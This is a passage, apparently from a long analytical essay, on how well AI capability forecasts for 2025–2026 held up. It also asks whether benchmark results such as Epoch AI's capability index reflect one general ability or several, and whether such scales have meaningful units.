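Progress in 2025 was instead slower than predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. The overall percentage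 depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, corrected a forecast she had made only seven weeks earlier. She works at METR and came third in the AI Digest survey. On 14 January she had predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a few hours because progress might have sped up.

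Then METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. The model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

So far her January forecast has held up better. At METR's pace, 27 hours in November would become about 35 by the end of December, within her original range. She knew the 12-hour figure was noisy, and Lee warned in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November implies a doubling time of about eight months, far slower than METR's trend. Either the estimate for Opus 4.6 was too high or the new tasks are harder for their length.

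Planned Obsolescence, her blog, also gives a reason why horizons might stop meaning much at this length. Several people can usefully divide up a month-long project but not a one-hour debugging job. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

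In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored ten of her other predictions. In each of five areas, she had named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing in 2026 and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance.

| Area | 80% task | Status on 13 August | 20% task | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
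| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent, much longer text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

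The Pokémon task ruled out special training and allowed only a basic program to connect the model to the game. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra considers not far from a typical ten-year-old's time.

Her probabilities add up to five successes over the year, or about three by mid-August if they came at an even rate. She had two clear successes, a probable one and a disputed one, which fits her impression that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The scoring is rough, since she left much of it to two AI models. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to suit AI. The wedding task, which depends on reliability and judgement over many weeks, was far from done.

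### Why another review found too much optimism

*2025 in AI predictions* reaches the opposite verdict from Todd, finding that nine of the 12 predictions it checked about 2025 had overestimated AI. One person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, but the best score was about 37%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Gary Marcus was right that, by the end of 2025, no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

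The review acknowledges a selection effect. People who make striking predictions about next year tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive by then. Suppose an ability will arrive in two years, and 100 people guess the date, half of them too early and half too late. If only those who expect it within a year post their guesses, every recorded prediction will be too early, even though the group had no bias. Most of Todd's evidence avoids this problem because it comes from panels and surveys that put the same question to everybody. But the choice of questions introduces another selection effect, because questions about benchmarks cover work that is easy to score.

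A count of true and false predictions also ignores the size of the error. One person in the review gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The review marks this as false, but AI solved one about nine months after the deadline. The researchers who predicted 2054 were wrong by 28 years, but a review of predictions about 2025 would not include their forecast.

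### Errors of pace, difficulty and definition

If forecasters misjudge the pace of progress, many of their forecasts should miss in the same direction, and by more as time passes. The shortfall after September 2024 and the low revenue forecasts both fit this pattern. AI 2027 mostly predicted faster progress than occurred, but part of the apparent error came from a mistake in a chart. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that METR's 80% horizon was rising at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, but at 1.04 times the pace of the curve their model should have produced.

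The FrontierMath score went from 40% to 94% while the general index rose at almost exactly the expected rate, so a faster general trend can't explain most of the jump. Either the problems were closer together in difficulty than forecasters assumed, or companies made unusually fast progress in mathematics. Todd also misjudged difficulty by expecting a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and original discoveries, and the median of 2054 suggests that many researchers did the same. The birthday party, by contrast, may have been harder than expected. AI seems able to do every part of the job, but Cotra found no clear public example of an AI doing the whole thing.

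Some forecasts are hard to score because their terms are disputed, or because the recorded result is missing or later changed. When Cotra announced that AI had met her forecast about a mathematics paper, readers objected that it could find proofs but not explain them well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she counts the forecast as beaten in spirit. Whether Amodei's 90% forecast came true depends on what counts as writing code, and the review rejects the number of lines as a relevant measure. In the AI Digest survey, one question about AI's ability to persuade had no result because OpenAI removed that category from its risk framework. After Epoch AI first published its comparison, the recorded OSWorld result rose from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error.

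### Extrapolation against judgement

Simple extrapolation has mostly done better than unaided judgement where a suitable series of past scores existed. The RE-Bench result fell between 0.9 and 1.2. Participants who forecast a score in that range relied somewhat more on past rates of improvement than the others did. Some of the higher forecasts were above 1.82, the maximum implied by the information in the survey.

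Extrapolation still depends on the choice of starting point. The top FrontierMath score was 40.7% at the end of 2025. Measured from o3's 24%, its log-odds had risen by 0.78 in a year, and another rise of that size would give 60% by the end of 2026. Measured from the 2% record just before o3, the rise was 3.5, and repeating it would give 96%. Even 60% is much closer to the outcome than Todd's forecast of 32%, but he made it before the last results of 2025 were available. Cotra used judgement to adjust her forecasts. Her small upward adjustment in January improved on the long-run trend, but a much larger one in March, after one striking result, has so far made her forecast worse.

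In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one to two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. People who extend trend lines had long expected AI to overtake the best forecasters in 2026 or 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark (Telling the Future, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus that summer, ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). Four of the professionals still finished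 ahead of every individual bot.

Cowen's answer was much better than Silver's. In the Metaculus series, the bots trailed the professionals by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 by spring 2026. Someone looking only at that series in mid-2025 would probably have sided with Silver, because the bots seemed to be falling further behind.

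## Whether one number can describe many abilities

A single number for capability can't show whether the jump in FrontierMath scores in 2026 came from unusually fast progress in mathematics. As Ho and colleagues acknowledge, it also can't show that one model is ahead of another in coding but behind it in understanding images. How much information is lost depends on how closely different abilities rise and fall together.

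### The case for one number

Epoch AI used rank correlations to measure how similarly two benchmarks order the same models. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one coding test is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on a mathematics test as to its rank on another coding test.

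If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.73 means that knowing a model's result on one test reduces the typical error in predicting its result on another by only about a third, since √(1 − 0.73²) is 0.68. Pooling many tests works better. The median correlation between the ECI and its component benchmarks is 0.90, which would cut the typical error by more than half. That figure is somewhat inflated because each benchmark helps to determine the index. The lowest correlation was only 0.46.

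METR's time horizons give a more independent check. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula for converting capability scores into time horizons to about 60% of the models METR had measured, and kept the rest to test it. The capability score predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the score on GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath did better, at 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average horizon every time, although most of METR's tasks involve software. A score that combines many tests can therefore predict a new measurement better than a single test that seems more relevant.

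### What principal component analysis finds

Principal component analysis (PCA) shows how much of the variation in a table of scores can be captured by one number per model. It usually starts by converting each score to the number of standard deviations above or below its benchmark's average, so that every benchmark counts equally. It then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, which is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation.

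If two tests, coding and vision, have a correlation of 0.73, the first component is 0.71 × coding + 0.71 × vision. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variation.) Each test has a variance of 1, for a total of 2, and the first component has a variance of 1 + 0.73, or 87% of the total. The second component, 0.71 × coding − 0.71 × vision, accounts for the other 13%. A model that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in coding and 0.5 above in vision scores 1.4 on the first component and 0.7 on the second, which means it is good overall and better at coding than its overall level would suggest.

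If K tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variance is:

(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

With many tests, the first component's share of the variance is close to the average correlation between tests. A large first component therefore mostly means that the average correlation is high, and isn't separate evidence for a general ability.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied PCA to the data behind the ECI. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. The first component explained about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it resembles a plain average.

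Half may sound low for an index that predicts scores well, but the other half was spread over many small components. Burnham compared them with the components of random data in a table of the same shape, a check called parallel analysis. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was on the borderline, and the rest looked like noise. These are the benchmarks with the largest weights in the second component:

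| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer through its screen | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Understanding physics from pictures | −0.28 |
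| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

Burnham first described this profile as good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools, but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. "Bad at vision" is a little too broad, since the two computer-use tests also require a model to read a screen. A colleague said of the profile, "it's Claude". Burnham named the component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

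Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, but not on GeoBench, which uses images. These prediction errors fit the same pattern, but they are weak confirmation because both analyses use much the same data. A component that is unrelated to an all-round average has to mix positive and negative weights, so the negative weights don't show that training a model for office work makes it worse at mathematics.

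### One ability or many separate investments

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

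AI systems have sometimes been narrow and sometimes general. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played at a superhuman level but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text from the web, yet they overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

The two explanations lead to very different forecasts for a new kind of task. Suppose someone creates a benchmark for work that no developer has trained models to do, and its difficulty is 0.55 units above the capability of the best model. In the deep world, the best model should score 50% about a year later, even if no company works on the task. In the contingent world, the score would hardly move until some company decided that the work was worth paying for, and might then climb within months. The date when the best model reached 50% would therefore depend on a business decision that forecasters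 can't predict from capability trends. General progress in the contingent world would also last only as long as revenue and investment let developers keep paying for every improvement.

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) suggest a possible mechanism for the deep world in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*. All large language models first learn to predict internet text, and they suggest that this shared training outweighs later differences. This is plausible for older models but less convincing for recent ones, because most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later stages of training.

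The evidence for the contingent world is also indirect. Burnham regards Claudiness as a small piece of it, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on training data for particular industries, although training on that data could also improve other skills. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) separated four abilities and found that mathematical skill was strongly associated with the amount of training data, whereas common-sense reasoning depended more on model size. If different inputs raise different abilities, a change in what companies buy can change which abilities grow fastest.

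A direct test would check whether scores still followed general capability on a benchmark of something unusual that no model had been trained on. Burnham points out that outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which biases the sample of new benchmarks.

A middle possibility is that abilities differ in level but advance together. METR's time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. If both double every four months, computer use lags software by 21 to 27 months. A forecaster could then take the date from the general trend and add the lag. But if the lag changes with companies' priorities, each kind of task needs its own trend.

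### Models from different years

High correlations can also arise simply because a data set includes both old and new models. Suppose that a model's result on each test is the sum of its general capability and a skill specific to that test, and that these specific skills are unrelated. If G and S are the standard deviations of general capability and specific skill among the models, the correlation between two tests is G²/(G² + S²). The figures here are invented:

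| Models compared | G | S | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years of releases | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| One year of releases | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The leading models this month | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |

The models are equally specialised in every row, but in the first row their wide range of general capability hides this. Epoch AI gives METR's time horizons as a real example, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank models with such different capabilities in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, by contrast, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests.

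*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines how much of the agreement comes from release dates. It uses a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, with complete results on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Zhu applied factor analysis, a relative of PCA that looks for hidden factors behind the variation that tests share and assumes each test also has some variation of its own, such as the effect of odd wording. Of the three factors Zhu extracted, the leading one accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. A curve based on release date alone explained half of the differences between models on that factor.

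Zhu then removed the date trend from every benchmark, and the leading factor's share fell to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Removing the trend also removes real progress, because later models are better partly for reasons unrelated to any particular test. The adjusted figure is therefore more relevant for choosing between current models than for forecasting several years of progress.

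Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor, G, has been weakening. The data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the scores are missing. Among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance, and 77% after Krakauer removed the time trend. The usual figure in tests of human abilities is 40–60%.

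When Krakauer analysed separate periods, the first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those from April to September 2024. For later models it was 64%, on a slightly smaller set of tests. Krakauer's explanation is that companies first took the same approach, using larger models and more data, and then began to specialise in reasoning, tools and code.

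That may be right, but the evidence is limited. The first two figures come from seven models each. The last comes from four, which is too few for parallel analysis, and the paper finds no statistically significant second factor in any period it could test. The first period is also twice as long as the second and includes both Llama 2 and Claude 3. A wider range of capability raises the first component's share even if specialisation stays the same, as in the invented example.

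Krakauer reports that after removing the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. The paper interprets this as trade-offs between abilities, a further sign of specialisation, but most of it follows from the arithmetic. The first component is almost a plain average of the five benchmarks, so what remains of each model's scores has to add up to about zero. Five remainders of equal size would have an average correlation of −0.25 even if they were pure noise.

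### Model size

Size raises a similar problem, because larger models tend to do better on most tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied 4,395 open models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks include spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between the groups was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted.

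An ordinary factor analysis of these scores produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation, and size explained nearly half of the differences on it. Kearns suspected that this "general ability" was largely a stand-in for size, and built the structured capabilities model to separate the two:

ability = w × ln(number of parameters) + remainder

transformed score on a test = weighted sum of abilities + error specific to the test

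The transformed score is the log-odds of success, corrected for guessing. Each ability has its own w, so model size can help some abilities more than others, and the remainder allows two models of the same size to differ in ability. The test-specific error keeps odd features of one test from distorting the ability estimates. This version no longer had a dominant factor, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

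The results don't support Kearns's conclusion that the general factor was illusory. An analysis of the transformed scores without any information about size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the dominant factor broke up because the scores were changed from percentages to log-odds, not because size was separated from ability. Even a close match between the factor and size would not make a general ability unreal, since larger models may be better at nearly everything.

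Kearns also tested predictions by hiding one group of questions at a time. For the hidden group, Kearns fitted the prediction on the models with the lowest 80% of scores and tested it on the top 20%, much as a forecaster has to predict better models from worse ones. The mean squared error was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for a method based on PCA, a difference that was not statistically significant. Predictions from model size alone had a far larger error of 3.56. Scores on other tests clearly contain a lot of information about ability that model size does not.

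### The choice of tests and models

Researchers who use factor analysis to count AI models' abilities have reached conflicting answers. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor across 591 models and 12 tests. Zhu describes a more recent analysis of 60 models and 44 benchmarks that found eight factors, using a looser rule for how many to keep.

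Studies of ordinary capability tests now mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' results on ten benchmarks. It used data from Artificial Analysis, as Zhu did, so the two results are not independent. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) also found that a general reasoning factor dominated 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

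*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance, and three explained 77%. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful (the correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77). In a single safety score, high results on one kind of test would therefore partly offset low results on the other. Scores on capability tests may correlate partly because people keep choosing tests of reasoning, mathematics and code.

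The choice of models also matters. The ADeLe Team, who are developing a different evaluation method, point out that factor analysis can find only abilities that vary between the models in the data, so it misses any ability that all of them have or all of them lack. This is a serious limitation for forecasting, because many of the most important questions are about things no current model can do. A study of today's models could find one factor even if later models will need a second ability that no model has yet.

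Even a single benchmark can measure more than one ability. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 open models to 14,042 questions. They estimated one ability for STEM subjects and another for the remaining subjects. The correlation between the two was 0.965, but using both predicted held-out answers better than using a single ability.

Paquin and Jain consider it a mistake to combine these abilities in one score. They show that picking the top 50 models by total score would miss about 22% of the top 50 for STEM. Two normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.965 would be expected to disagree on a similar share of the top 50 out of 1,000, because models near the top have such similar scores. For measuring several years of progress, however, that correlation is very high, and splitting the score would change little.

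Their broader claim, that the MMLU total mainly reflects recall of facts rather than reasoning, has weaker support. They estimated each question's demands from features of its text, such as the number of names it contained and the number of logical steps it seemed to involve. Together, these features explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty across the whole test.

### Whether more numbers predict better

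A good test of a richer description is whether it improves predictions. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench, from the other 11 benchmarks in the data. The table shows the best result for each kind of information, with errors in standard deviations of the score.

| Information used | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
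| Release timing and model scale | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Three factors | 0.81 | 0.43 |

Replacing date and scale with one average cut the error by 36%, and replacing the average with three factors cut it by another 9%. The second gain was statistically significant, and Zhu found a similar gain for seven of the eight other benchmarks. The three factors predicted less accurately than the average when Zhu used decision trees, which sort models through a series of yes-or-no splits, but the trees fitted the data less well than weighted sums.

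Parallel analysis of the same data supported only one factor, although three factors gave better predictions. These results are compatible because parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it stands out clearly from random noise, which is hard with 96 rows of data. A small factor can fail this test and still improve predictions slightly.

A Bayesian extension of the ECI from summer 2026 estimates four abilities for each model and adds groups of people as test-takers. It responds to a pattern that no single scale can reproduce. Most people score nearly perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. The expected score is:

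f + (1 − f) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here f is the score from guessing, each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, each a is the benchmark's weight for that ability, and d is a difficulty term. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The four abilities can be tentatively named after what is tested by the benchmarks that depend most on a single ability: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests).

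On this measure, the best models had passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning by late August 2026, including committees of experts. In fluid intelligence, they probably did better than average people but worse than experts, and if the trend continued, they would pass individual experts in spring 2027. They lead in science partly because the tests reward broad recall. Even people with a doctorate in the field get only 43% on one of the chemistry tests.

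Using four abilities predicted left-out scores far better than using one. Some of that advantage probably comes from the human results, which a single scale was bound to fit badly. The test also involved predicting missing scores for known models on known benchmarks, which is easier than forecasting scores for models that don't exist yet.

The extra detail is hard to estimate reliably. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced different sets of abilities. The final version assumes that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything, and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved some of the forecast dates by years. Nobody has run current frontier models on the tests that best define legacy QA, so the models' positions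 on that scale come almost entirely from the assumptions.

ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) avoids the problem of unstable factors by fixing the abilities in advance. It uses written criteria to rate how much a task demands on each of 18 scales, which include attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. A model's ability profile is based on its success at different levels of demand. Comparing that profile with the demands of a new task predicts the model's chance of success. Adding new models or benchmarks can shift the ECI's scale, but it doesn't shift ADeLe's.

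The profiles can also show what a benchmark tests. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that each of 14 benchmarks is said to measure with those its questions require. SciBench had the best match, at 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero. A forecast for a benchmark called "Reasoning" may therefore be about abilities other than reasoning.

The ADeLe Team tested the predictions on 15 models using AUROC, the probability that the method gives a higher chance of success to a task the model solved than to one it failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For kinds of task the method had not seen, the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.85, only slightly worse than for new examples of familiar tasks. This is useful evidence that a profile can help predict performance on new kinds of task.

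The ADeLe Team argues that a single dimension has less predictive power, but its results don't establish that 18 numbers forecast better than one. They don't include a direct comparison with the ECI, and the newest models tested date from around the start of 2025. A profile also describes a model that already exists. Forecasting a future model would require extending a separate trend for each ability, each based on less data than the ECI's single trend. That could be worth the extra uncertainty for a task that draws on an unusual mix of abilities, but Zhu's results suggest that one number already captures most of what can be predicted about a typical reasoning or coding benchmark.

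## Whether the scale has meaningful units

A single number may rank AI models well without measuring how far apart they are in capability. Fitting a straight trend line to the ECI assumes that a rise from 140 to 150 is as much progress as a rise from 150 to 160. This is justified only if the ECI is an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability.

### Order and distance

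An ordinal scale gives only an order. On an interval scale, equal steps also stand for equal amounts. Both terms come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 list, which *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) applies to AI tests. Celsius is an interval scale. The rise from 20 °C to 30 °C is half as large as the rise from 100 °C to 120 °C, and the same is true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 36 degrees. Converting only shifts and stretches the scale (F = 1.8C + 32), so the ratio between any two gaps stays the same. With an ordinal scale, all relabellings that keep the order are equally valid.

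Exam marks usually work as an ordinal scale, though they look like an interval one. If three pupils get 3, 4 and 6 out of 10 in a maths test, the third is probably the best at maths. But the difference in ability between the second and third pupils needn't be twice that between the first and second, because the teacher could have brought the top two marks closer together by replacing some medium-difficulty questions with very hard ones.

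Fixing two reference points doesn't turn a ranking into an interval scale. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) gives freezing and boiling water as the familiar reference points for temperature. But a mercury thermometer and an alcohol one that agree at two marked points still differ slightly in between, because the liquids expand differently. The ECI's anchor models likewise fix only two points, and the equation determines the rest of the spacing.

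### The argument that capability has no good vertical axis

Calling AI progress exponential or slowing requires a chart whose vertical axis is an interval scale of capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no such axis exists. A score has to be linked to the thing the test measures, and that thing to what people care about. Both links can be loose and still preserve rankings, but they must be almost exact to preserve equal intervals.

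Raw scores don't have meaningful units. In an autopilot, nearly all the value may lie in the last fraction of a per cent of reliability, while a system that makes scientific discoveries would be transformative at almost any success rate. An earlier essay, Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, uses FrontierMath as an example. A gain of 20 percentage points there means solving 60 more of the 300 problems. That could reflect a real acceleration in mathematics or one new skill that unlocked 60 similar problems, and one can't tell which from the total score.

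Elo ratings have more meaningful units, because a given lead implies the same chance of winning at any level. Ignoring draws, a player rated A beats a player rated B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning. But Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two players' strengths. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo and therefore exponentially in strength. When papers contrast "linear" progress in chess with exponential progress elsewhere, the difference may only be one of units.

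Elo also measures winning, which is rarely what matters outside games. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% or more will choose almost at random. An Elo rating based on these hiring decisions would place Alice far above Bob in the first case and about level with him in the second, even though she is 10% more productive in both.

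Lewis compares the ECI to IQ. Traditional IQ scoring ranks people and then fits the ranks to a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition. In the ECI, the logistic function defines the size of a step. On any benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but adds that other things people care about needn't be linear in ECI points.

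People's impressions don't clearly support the claim that the steps are equal, and impressiveness is too vague to confirm it anyway. In an extended fit, Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 might be double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, yet many people found the later step less impressive. They suggest that the many releases in between made GPT-5 seem less impressive, or that sparse data made the early scores unreliable. Lewis thinks the sizes of the jumps are artefacts of the equation.

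### One record on three scales

Suppose that the best model's score rises by exactly 14 ECI points a year. The next table also shows the same models on two other scales. On the stretched scale, each ECI point counts for about 2% more than the one below it, and on the compressed scale for about 2% less. With x for the ECI score minus 150, the rules are:

stretched score = 150 + 60.7(e^(0.02x) − 1)

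compressed score = 150 + 40.7(1 − e^(−0.02x))

Both rules keep every ranking, and both leave the anchor models at 130 and 150.

| Year | ECI | Stretched (gain) | Compressed (gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 122 | 124.0 | 119.5 |
| 1 | 136 | 135.2 (11.2) | 136.9 (17.4) |
| 2 | 150 | 150.0 (14.8) | 150.0 (13.1) |
| 3 | 164 | 169.6 (19.6) | 159.9 (9.9) |
| 4 | 178 | 195.5 (25.9) | 167.4 (7.5) |

Progress is steady in the first column, speeds up in the second and slows down in the third, even though the models are the same in all three.

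Converting capability scores to METR time horizons stretches the scale in the same way, but much more strongly. If the score rises by a steady 0.55 units a year, the time horizon is multiplied by about 7.6 each year, so it grows exponentially while the score grows linearly.

Real scores are noisy, and this makes the problem worse for forecasters. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a record on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026, from o1-mini at 136.6 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. Fitting a straight line to these 13 scores on each of the three scales, and extending it, gives:

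| Scale | Fit of a straight line (R²) | Date for ECI 170 | Date for ECI 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 0.978 | October 2026 | November 2027 |
| ECI | 0.979 | January 2027 | February 2029 |
| Stretched | 0.966 | April 2027 | July 2031 |

All three lines fit the past well. Changing the units doesn't by itself change any date. If a forecaster redrew the straight ECI line on the stretched scale, it would curve upward but still reach the target in February 2029. The dates differ because each forecaster assumes that progress will continue in a straight line on a different scale, and the choice of scale affects which future looks like a simple continuation of the past.

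### Tests that follow the models

Benchmarks change with the models they measure, because designers want tests that separate current models and so write many tasks near the current frontier. Vaintrob adds that benchmarks are not very independent, so 20 of them showing the same trend might provide only as much evidence as about three separate observations.

Lewis thinks this may explain the measured acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. If a larger share of the tests cover what the newest models do best, those models' scores on a general index rise faster than their general capability. In Lewis's analysis of the ECI data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as high on average as older ones, or about twice as high without the penalty that pulls slopes towards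 zero.

METR's suite has a similar divide between its very short tasks and its longer ones. Lewis argues that success probably falls more sharply with difficulty among the longer tasks. Steady progress would then look faster once models moved on to those tasks, which happened at about the same time. The ECI and the time horizon may therefore both show faster progress in 2024 because they share the same distortion.

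This suspicion is plausible but unproven. Lewis concedes that newer benchmarks may have steeper slopes because they really do separate models more sharply, in which case the equation accounts for the difference correctly. Older benchmarks may also have shallow estimated slopes because most of the tested models score near the maximum on them.

Researchers can reduce the problem by fixing part of the scale. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, holds a set of anchor benchmarks fixed so that recent benchmarks with few results can't distort the scale, then repeats the fit with different anchors. *CurveShift* (2026) sets out a more direct test. It takes difficulty from an outside source and checks whether the curve linking difficulty to success has the same shape before and after the introduction of reasoning models.

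### If the logistic curve is true

The best defence of the ECI's intervals is that if every benchmark follows a logistic curve, the scores determine the spacing between models once a zero and a unit are chosen. The stretched scale would then be wrong, because the benchmarks' curves would not be logistic on it.

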